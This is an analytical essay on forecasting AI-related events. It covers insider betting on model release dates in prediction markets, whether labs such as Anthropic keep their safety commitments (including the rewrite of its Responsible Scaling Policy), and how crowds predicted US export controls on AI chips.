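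Fan and colleagues then separated two questions that a single price mixes together. Polymarket often lists the same event with several deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders gave a strike a 20% chance by that date and a 75% chance by the end of the year. If a strike was coming at all that year, they therefore thought there was a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come by 28 February. In general,

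F(d) = π × G(d),

where F(d) is the probability that the event happens by date d, π is the probability that it happens by the last deadline, and G(d) is the probability that it happens by d if it happens at all.

The researchers scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This score is the sum of one part for whether the event happens and another for when. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about when, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true share could be zero. For 50 events, the researchers also looked for the first deadline that traders priced at 50% or higher. They found one for 42 of them, and it fell a median of 18 days after the event.

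This makes releases harder to forecast, because there is rarely much doubt that a successful lab will release another model, and nearly all the uncertainty is about the date. Launch dates are private, unlike the dates of interest-rate decisions, but labs leave more public hints before a launch than governments do before a military strike. Market prices on releases may therefore be more accurate than prices on strikes, but this study can't show by how much.

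### Bets that looked informed

People who know a developer's private release schedule could make money on prediction markets. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee who had used its confidential information in connection with such markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets were about a model release or whether they won.

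The evidence that insiders placed other bets on OpenAI is circumstantial. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspicious. It looked for new accounts, short trading histories and large bets. The flagged bets went back to March 2023 and covered events including the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 accounts with no previous trades bet a combined $309,486 on the correct outcome.

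In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information reported that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Nobody has publicly shown who owned the accounts.

New accounts and good timing can have innocent explanations too. A leak or a hint from an executive can draw newcomers into a market just before a launch, as may have happened with GPT-5. Anyone who searches for suspicious patterns after the result is known will also find some winners who were only lucky. Still, 13 new accounts betting an average of almost $24,000 each on one product launch would be a strange coincidence.

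In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used an internal tool to see confidential data, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Fortune (2026) reports that the bets were on Google's annual list of popular searches. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, a blog post from before the charges, says the same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Gemini 3 would launch. Prosecutors did not mention Gemini when they announced the charges.

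None of this has gone to trial. In September the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling rather than financial contracts, that American law does not apply to a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. These arguments are mostly legal, and the lawyers did not flatly deny that he had used internal information.

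Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, looked for the same pattern across more than 93,000 Polymarket markets. They scored each account's bets in each market on profit, timing, how one-sided they were, and their size compared with other traders' bets and the account's own history. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs, which won 69.9% of the time, and estimated about $143 million in unusual profits. Profit was one of the criteria, so some of the high win rate comes from the selection. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts stresses that the method is a statistical screen and can't prove how anyone got their information.

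### How an informed bet moves the price

A trader with no secrets can still learn from other people's orders. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of coming out by Friday. One trader in ten knows the answer, and buys if the release is coming or sells if it is not. The other nine buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it is not coming, only the random traders buy, and the probability is 0.45. After one purchase, the chance of a release is

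(0.20 × 0.55) / (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.45) = 0.234.

The price should therefore rise from 20 cents to about 23. Each further purchase multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Thirteen purchases in a row multiply them by 13.6, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. A sale cancels a purchase, so only the surplus of purchases over sales matters. When a release is coming, purchases outnumber sales by about 10 in every 100 orders, so a surplus of 13 would typically take 130 orders to build up.

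The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard version of this reasoning in 1985. The result depends on the share of traders who are informed, which nobody observes. If only 3% are informed, 13 straight purchases raise the probability to 35%. The reasoning also assumes that each order comes from a different person. If one person had opened all 13 accounts before OpenAI's browser launch, their purchases should count as roughly one, and the right price in this example would be 23 cents instead of 77.

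Real prices also depend on how much money is available to take the other side of a bet. Miller notes that $930 was enough to move the GPT-5.5 price by five percentage points. A small bet could therefore move a thin market a long way, whether it came from an insider or from someone who had misread a rumour.

### Do insiders make markets more accurate?

In the example, the informed traders make the price more accurate, and some people welcome them for that reason. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised his market for giving people a "financial incentive to divulge information", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Its rival Kalshi bans insider trading.

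The reply is that insiders need someone to trade against. In a simple example, a dealer is willing to buy or sell at any time and wants to break even. If one trader in ten is informed, the dealer must charge 23 cents for a contract and pay only 17, because a buyer may have good news and a seller may have bad news. If three in ten are informed, the prices become 32 and 12 cents. An ordinary trader who buys and then has to sell loses 6 cents in the first case and 20 in the second. Some ordinary traders will leave, which raises the share of insiders and widens the gap further. The economist Eric Zitzewitz similarly argues in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that these markets need plenty of uninformed traders to work.

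So far, total trading shows no sign of such a collapse. Prediction markets worldwide handled about $24 billion in April 2026, after months of publicity about insiders. But trading on sports and elections could keep the total high even if traders abandoned small markets on AI launches.

Evidence is mixed on whether markets with more informed traders are more accurate. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that markets with more "toxic" trading, a measure meant to pick up informed traders, had worse Brier scores. Insiders might make markets less accurate, or they might choose markets where the public knows little. Markets with a wide gap between buying and selling prices were more accurate, which the researchers attribute to specialists trading in obscure markets that casual bettors avoid.

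*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an estimate that 3.14% of Polymarket accounts cause most of the movement of prices towards the truth. Most of these traders are probably skilled rather than insiders, since the same research identified only 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts as possibly trading on inside information.

Insiders also tend to trade late. Waiting until the last hours ties up their money for less time and leaves less chance that the plan will change. Fan and colleagues found that recent purchases by new accounts, large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing did not help predict an event within the next three days once the current price was taken into account. A price that becomes accurate the evening before a launch is of little use to someone who has to plan around it. The insiders' profits also come from the ordinary traders who might have provided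 an earlier estimate. The case for tolerating insiders in markets on release dates therefore looks weak.

### Why deciders hide and bluff

If secrecy causes so much trouble, why don't the people with the facts announce them? The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar puzzle with higher stakes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting, yet wars still happen.

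Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1, a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each of them, and A would win with probability 0.6. A can expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.3. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory is better for both than a war.

Now suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.9. A will refuse anything below 0.8, but B still believes the chance is 0.6 and will offer no more than 0.7. They fight, although B would have given up much more if it had known. A could tell B about the weapon, but B has little reason to believe it, because a weak A would make the same claim to get a better deal. Fearon calls this an incentive to misrepresent. Showing B the weapon might convince it, but would also help B prepare a defence. A signal is believable only if a bluffer would lose too much by sending it.

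Saying that its next model is only weeks away may help a lab keep customers and attract investors, and a lab whose model is months away has just as much reason to say it. A forecaster should therefore give such statements less weight than actions that are hard to fake, such as giving outside developers a working version. A lab may also stay quiet about a model that is nearly ready, because customers might put off buying the current one and rivals could time their own launches to compete with it.

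The political scientist Erik Gartzke, whose work Fan and colleagues cite, concludes that private information and bluffing make the start of a war inherently hard to predict. If the decisive facts were public, the two sides could have used them to reach a deal instead of fighting. Better forecasting methods can't fully overcome this, because someone is trying to hide the missing facts.

Governments hide some plans more carefully than others. Fan and colleagues found that, for events that went on to happen, the median price one day before the news was 97% for talks, meetings and calls, 76% for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32% for military strikes. Strikes are harder to foresee because they depend on surprise, while a summit needs public preparation. New limits on chip exports are probably most similar to the sanctions and diplomatic measures, though that group had only 18 events.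 Governments have some reason to keep such limits quiet, since buyers who hear of them early can stockpile chips.

Government secrets leak into markets too. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to make about $409,881 from 13 Polymarket trades around the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026)). A judge set the trial for December (Law360, *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial*). Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that long-shot bets in military markets won 52% of the time, far more often than their odds implied.

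Even so, outsiders may get almost no warning. Six new accounts made about $1.2 million from the American strike on Iran, mostly by betting that it would come by 28 February. The price of that contract implied a 7% chance the day before, and still only 17% when one of the six accounts placed its first bet, 71 minutes before the news broke.

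## Can anyone predict whether a lab will keep its safety commitments?

Safety commitments are the public promises that labs make to test, secure, delay or withhold their models. They are harder to forecast than model releases, which everyone can see, because outsiders may never find out that a lab has broken a promise. Even after a deadline has passed, people may disagree about whether the lab did what it promised.

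### What outsiders can check

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the report on the lab's website. Promises of outside testing are harder to check, because the lab or the tester has to confirm that the testing happened and say how much access the tester had. Outsiders mostly can't check security promises, because a lab that described exactly how it protects its model weights would help thieves. They may learn of a weakness only after a theft.

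It is even harder to predict whether a lab will keep a promise to pause. These promises apply only if a model turns out to be dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready, and the lab itself usually judges both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares three labs' policies. All three set conditions for halting development and allow the lab to update the policy later.

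### What the audits found

In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no items. A company got a point for each item if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had met the item. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Scores varied widely by type of commitment.

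| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Report what people should not use it for | 94% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect the model weights | 17% |
| Share safety information with the government | 12.5% |

(The paper also gives 23% for protecting model weights, but its scores for individual companies work out at 17%.)

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence. A lab with excellent security might have kept quiet about it. High scores can also mislead. Every company reported what its models could do, but they might have done so without any promise because it is good advertising.

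The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. A forecaster asking about OpenAI or Google should therefore start from 74% and adjust for the type of promise.

Sixteen companies made another set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the UK government later added more companies to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework saying which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk down.

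The frameworks were due by a second summit in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the then twenty signatories had still not published a framework by November. So about 60% had published one, the easiest part of the promise, within eighteen months. In early 2026 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted twelve companies with such frameworks. That suggests little further progress, although the two lists may not cover exactly the same companies.

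These figures are useful base rates for how often labs keep promises to publish. They are little help in predicting whether a lab would stop work on a valuable model, because neither audit covers a case in which a lab clearly had to stop.

### Why the question is hard to write

It is hard to write clear resolution criteria for the question "Will a lab break its safety promise?" Early lab policies used a lot of vague language. Google DeepMind listed protections that "may" apply to its models. OpenAI said that if a model reached its highest risk level, the company would focus on solving the problem. Anthropic promised security that would make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely", without giving a probability or saying who would estimate it.

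A question writer could count only sentences in which a lab says it "will" or "commits to" do something, but would still have to decide what counts as breaking a promise. Most people would call it a breach if a lab ignored a rule that was still in force, but they disagree about whether it is a breach if the lab formally deletes the rule first.

The question writer also has to decide what evidence to accept. If the question requires an admission by the lab or a credible news report, a promise broken in secret resolves as kept. Under a generous reading of Anthropic's security promise, a violation would be almost impossible to prove, because someone would have to show that the company's leaders thought theft was likely and did nothing about it.

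Wang and colleagues had similar trouble even with published documents. Two of them scored every item independently and disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 scores. One item was whether a company takes steps to protect children. They gave Meta the point for working with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The forecasts so far

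Most public forecasts avoid these problems by focusing on a specific, visible action. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* concerns a joint statement by at least three leading labs. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI have triggered its 'Assist Clause'* (2023) refers to OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if it comes close to building human-level AI first. Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs practice implementing emergency response plans* covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

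The table also includes a play-money Manifold market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, about whether Anthropic's security commitments would make it pause for at least a month. "RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework.

| Event | Forecasts, earliest first | Forecasters | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab announces a pause in large training runs before 2026 | 2.5%, 0.1% | 129 | No |
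| Three labs jointly limit capabilities before 2026 | 10% | – | No |
| OpenAI triggers its assist clause before 2026 | 12%, 3.3%, 1% | 29 | No |
| Labs practise emergency plans before 2025 | 0.1% for each lab | 20 | No, for all three |
| Anthropic's 2023 security rules force a pause | 21%, 11% | 29 | No known pause |

All five questions were easy to answer "no". Each asked about an unusual step that would be burdensome or awkward for a lab, and someone who gave them all a 0% chance would have beaten the crowd. The same forecast would have been wrong on another Metaculus question, whether a leading lab would have no safety team by 2026, which resolved "yes". The 0.1% forecasts also came late, when little time was left for anything to happen.

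Other questions produced a similar pattern. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) drew forecasts from 52 people on whether dangerous capabilities would lead to a pause before 2025, and the answer was no for all three labs. The same two writers asked about a smaller step in *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*. OpenAI created one by the deadline, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

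The same low forecast for a pause can be consistent with very different opinions of a lab. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one lab's model will meet the lab's conditions for a pause before the deadline, and a 5% chance that the lab would then pause. The forecast is 2.5%. It is also 2.5% for a second lab with a 5% chance of meeting its conditions and a 50% chance of then pausing. If its conditions were met, the first lab would almost certainly break its promise, while the second might well keep it.

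To separate the two, forecasters would need a conditional question, such as "If a lab says a model has met its conditions for a pause, will it pause?" Even this question depends on the lab being willing to say that the conditions have been met.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If they weren't ready, it would pause. The safeguards came in numbered levels. Anthropic described level 3 in detail but left levels 4 and 5 largely undefined, planning to fill them in later.

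Anthropic activated level 3 in May 2025. On 24 February 2026, before it had reached the higher levels, it published version 3.0 of the policy and dropped the promise to pause. It kept the level 3 safeguards, but stricter measures, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

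Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The second reason was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable governments, which RAND had concluded was "currently not possible".

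Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its rules would require a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed those thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. If he is right, the promise to pause was making the company's risk assessments less trustworthy.

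Critics saw version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of it. A third objected that a promise the company can change at any time isn't a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some observers now consider labs' safety commitments worthless.

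Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's policy change but came to view it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to leave it in the policy and ignore it when it applies. They also value the new risk reports, although Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

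Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on the definition. Anthropic formally weakened a commitment, so it broke its promise if weakening counts. If only violations of the policy in force count, it did not, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and it says it was not yet in a situation that required a pause. Two forecasters who predicted the same events could therefore get opposite scores if they were judged by different definitions.

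### Did anyone see it coming?

Nobody appears to have published a scored forecast on whether Anthropic would drop its promise to pause. The Manifold market came closest, putting the chance of a pause at 21% in February 2025 and 11% in October. When a trader asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced its security commitments, the market's creator said the market would resolve No unless the new ones were clearly stronger. Traders could therefore have bet against a pause because they expected Anthropic to weaken its rules, meet them on time, or find that they didn't apply.

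Public signs suggested that the promise was fragile. From the beginning, the policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any competitor about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. METR had recommended this kind of flexibility in 2023. Shortly before the 2026 change, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

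Anthropic had also revised the policy three times between September 2023 and May 2025. From those revisions alone, a forecaster could have expected another within a year or so, but could not have known that it would remove the promise to pause.

Insiders had much better information. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. Someone who knew that could have forecast the change far more confidently than an outsider who had heard employees describe the policy as binding.

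After the announcement, some people said the result had been obvious. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI labs, asked readers to credit him with having called the policy empty. A reader asked in reply where he had said so in advance. Without a dated probability, readers can't tell a good forecast from hindsight. Williams and Freund also say they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they wrote this after the change.

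Someone who always expects labs to put business first would have missed some cases of restraint. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave only selected organisations access for defensive work. Less than two months earlier, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had removed the references to cyber operations, so a forecaster who relied on the policy would have had little reason to expect this decision. The decision also would not have counted in a prediction market on pausing training, because Anthropic delayed the model's release rather than its development.

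One case can't establish how often labs show restraint, and a lab gives up less by limiting access to a model than by pausing, because it can keep improving the model. Still, the case suggests that forecasters should ask separately about training, internal use and public release.

### Why early promises get revised

An example with invented numbers shows why a lab might make a promise sincerely and later abandon it. Suppose promising to pause brings a lab goodwill worth 8 units. The lab thinks there is a 20% chance that it will ever have to pause, and that it would lose 30 units if it did. The expected loss is 6 units (0.2 × 30), so the promise looks worthwhile. But if the lab does have to pause, it faces the full loss of 30, which gives it a reason to break the promise.

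If the conditions for a pause are later met, the lab's loss from keeping its promise rises from 6 units to 30, and it has already enjoyed the goodwill. If breaking the promise would do 15 units of damage to its reputation, the lab is better off breaking it. It might do better still by rewriting the promise early and explaining why, if it would lose only 5 units that way. On these numbers, the most likely outcome is a formal revision before the conditions are met, which is roughly what happened at Anthropic.

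The lab may also misjudge how hard its commitments will be to keep. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, says the targets came from asking what would make the risks low, without enough attention to whether a company could achieve them. He had assumed companies would object to anything unrealistic. Anthropic met level 3, which it had defined in detail and which proved practical. He saw no plausible way to be ready for the higher levels in time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as much.

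A promise is at risk if keeping it would likely hurt the lab much more now than when the lab made it, even if the wording is strong. A promise to publish a report every six months should be much safer, because publishing one takes little effort and everyone will notice if it is missing. Small revisions are also common. By late May 2026, Anthropic had published versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, so a forecast about one of its promises needs to specify the version.

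Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company will pause or significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. He has inside knowledge, but also a reason to defend the change he led. His forecast agrees with the very low probabilities on Metaculus, and so far no event has contradicted it.

### When one lab's promise depends on its rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes promises that depend on what other companies do. They apply to "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could make two years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, the company promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. It can end the delay sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

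Anthropic will also delay if all its competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and its own are worse. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay.

Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. A forecaster who knows nothing about the competitors should therefore expect less caution than before.

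To forecast a delay under the second promise, a forecaster must first predict whether every relevant competitor will have strong safety measures. Suppose there are four competitors, and each has an 80% chance of having them. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four will is 41% (0.8⁴). But labs copy one another, and many based their policies on Anthropic's. If all four always made the same choice, the probability would be 80%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how closely the labs follow each other, and there is little data on that.

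Even when all its competitors are careful, Anthropic needs strong evidence of this before it would delay, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to be sure. If it had that evidence, it would delay only if its own safeguards were worse than theirs. Each of these conditions makes a delay less likely.

An agreement among labs could make a pause more likely by reducing each lab's fear of falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development if necessary. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs agree on joint limits. If labs signed and enforced such an agreement, forecasts that assume each lab acts alone would need to change.

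### The next tests

Several forecasting questions are still open. A market on Solflare gave a 13% chance of a safety pause at any of four labs before 2027. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* later fell to 10% from 22% in October 2025. Forecasters have become more pessimistic about outside testing. They once gave a 51% chance that a lab would release a leading model in 2029 without a third-party test for dangerous capabilities, and Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier* lists a more recent forecast of 75%.

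A more immediate test comes on 31 December 2026. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, six companies have until then to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

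Judging by the earlier audits, most of the companies will probably hire an auditor, because doing so is much cheaper than pausing and fairly easy to check. It is less certain that all six will. If each has a 90% chance of meeting the deadline and the chances are independent, the chance that all six will meet it is only 53%. Pressure from the White House could raise that figure by pushing them all to comply. But the companies must have auditors in place before the minimum standards are due, so a company could meet the December deadline before anyone knows how demanding the audits will be.

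## How well have export controls and other government actions on AI been predicted?

Forecasts of government decisions on AI have a longer record than forecasts of labs' safety promises. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, launched Foretell, a crowd-forecasting site for technology and security policy. It soon had about 1,000 members, mostly graduate students in relevant fields (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020, *Future Indices*). The University of Maryland later ran the project as INFER, and RAND then made it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025 RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy, but it has since closed. By its own count, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts.

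Foretell's founders wanted to help with questions that are too big to score, such as whether tension between the United States and China would grow. They chose measurable trends that would accompany it, such as trade, visas and Pentagon spending on AI, and the crowd forecast each one. The founders then compared the crowd's figure with a projection of the past trend:

trend departure = (forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% interval.

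Trade with China in 2020 was projected to be $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd expected $510 billion, which was 0.8 interval widths below the projection. The actual figure was $560 billion, so the crowd was off by 0.3 interval widths and the projection by 0.5.

CSET reported that across the first 16 trends, the crowd's average error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. About half of that lead came from two trends, software jobs open to remote work and visas for Chinese nationals, in the first year of the pandemic. CSET also warned that some forecasters may have seen part of the data they were predicting. The two trends in Pentagon AI spending are the closest to government policy. The crowd beat the projection on contracts and tied with it on grants. But a spending total combines many small decisions, while most questions about export controls depend on a single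 decision.

### Early forecasts on chips

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. In early September 2020, a Defense Department representative said the administration was considering adding SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. On the forecasting platform Foretell, 85 people had four weeks to predict whether this would happen by 14 October, and their final forecast was 18% (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020)). The Commerce Department didn't add SMIC until 18 December (Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020)).

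The Commerce Department had already restricted SMIC in another way. In September it told American chip companies they needed a licence to export certain technologies to SMIC, because it feared the Chinese military would benefit, as CSET noted at the time. For a company selling chipmaking equipment, this had some of the same effect as a listing. A forecaster who said 0% on the Foretell question would have scored perfectly, but could still have been badly wrong about SMIC's access to American equipment.

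The final forecast of 18% is also surprisingly high, since almost no time was left for a listing. The 85 people made only 172 forecasts, about two each, so many had probably stopped updating.

The next question had better criteria. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020) covered five other Chinese companies and counted private notices to the chip industry as well as listings. The crowd gave a 64% chance that none of the five would face new controls in 2021, and none did. Forecasting ended on 1 April, with nine months of the year left, so this was a harder forecast than the one on SMIC.

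In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US government was considering new limits on AI chips, including the A800, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the existing limits. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) drew 51 forecasters, whose final forecast was 10%. The criteria required a rule to be in effect by the deadline. The Commerce Department published a rule covering the A800 in October, but it did not take effect until 17 November, a week after the deadline.

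| Question | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC on the Entity List by 14 October 2020 | 18% | No, but listed on 18 December |
| No new controls on five other chipmakers in 2021 | 64% | Yes |
| A ban on A800 exports to China by 10 November 2023 | 10% | No, but a rule took effect on 17 November |
| New broad AI export controls, May to December 2025 | 5% | No |

All four questions ended with no new control, the outcome the crowd had favoured each time. But in two of the four cases, the control formally took effect within ten weeks of the deadline. Anyone reassured by the 10% forecast for the A800 would have been misled even sooner, because on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the chip immediately. Nvidia disclosed this the next day. The question still closed No because its criteria used the published rule's effective date. Asking about several deadlines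 at once, as Polymarket often does, would have shown whether forecasters expected no ban at all or just a later one.

Scores on such questions can also depend on a single surprise. The RAND Forecasting Initiative archived one Foretell member's results from 2020. On five questions about whether a government would act, including the SMIC one, this person's score was within about 0.01 of other forecasters' scores. On a sixth, about new European restrictions on Huawei's 5G equipment, it was 0.73 worse.

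### How 55% became 5%

The crowd was much less sure about the 2025 export-control question when it opened. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a member's page from December, lists a consensus of 10%, down 45 percentage points since 9 May. The crowd therefore put the chance of new controls at 55% in early May. That forecast had a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than a 50% forecast would have had.

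There was reason to expect a new rule, because the Commerce Department promised a replacement when it dropped the previous administration's AI export rule that month.

The later fall to 10% sounds like learning, but the calendar alone could explain it. Suppose the 55% was right and the rule was equally likely to arrive on any day. The chance of getting through all 237 days without one is 45%. If nothing has happened and 21 days remain, the chance that it still comes is

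1 − 0.45^(21/237) ≈ 7%.

The crowd's forecast was 10%. Its members could have reached that figure just by noticing that no rule had appeared, without following any other news about chip policy since May.

### Reversals on chips for China

While forecasters waited for broader controls, the US government loosened the ones it had. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but by August the chip was on sale again, with a 15% fee for the government (Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025), *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*). In December President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to match, so that it would review licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*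 (2026)).

Anyone watching only for new regulations would have missed much of this. The government said it expected 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue, but Fortune (2025) reported that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia warned investors that paying could expose it to lawsuits. Knowing earlier policy may also have misled forecasters. Brookings recounts that Jake Sullivan, the previous national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts". Someone who shared his view of the risks could easily have assumed that no president would approve the sales.

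About 1,800 people made forecasts on a Metaculus question about whether any Nvidia GPUs better than the H200 would be allowed to be sold to China by mid-March 2026. The answer was no, and the January rule kept the presumption of refusal for chips above the H200. A forecaster might have expected a third reversal after two in the same direction, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in August 2025 that selling China a version of the newer Blackwell chip was "a real possibility".

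Days after Washington cleared the H200, Chinese authorities reportedly blocked it. Forecasting whether the chips will arrive therefore means multiplying the probability that Washington allows the sale by the probability that Beijing also allows it if Washington has. Kalshi's contract on H200 deliveries before 2027 depends on both, because a chip must physically reach mainland China, and licences, orders and payments do not count. According to Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026), an automated market summary, the contract's price jumped from 7% to 79% on 19 May 2026, with no news that day to explain it. The true chance is unlikely to have risen that much in a day, since the United States had already approved some sales earlier that month and deliveries had stalled on the Chinese side.

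The next tightening had been discussed publicly for longer. Chinese companies could avoid the chip controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. RAND's question writers had noted official discussions about controlling cloud access in 2025, and IST was analysing remote-access rules by February 2026. An attentive forecaster could have predicted this rule, though perhaps not the month. RAND's 2025 question on AI export controls had closed almost eleven months before the rule took effect.

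### What groups of experts predicted

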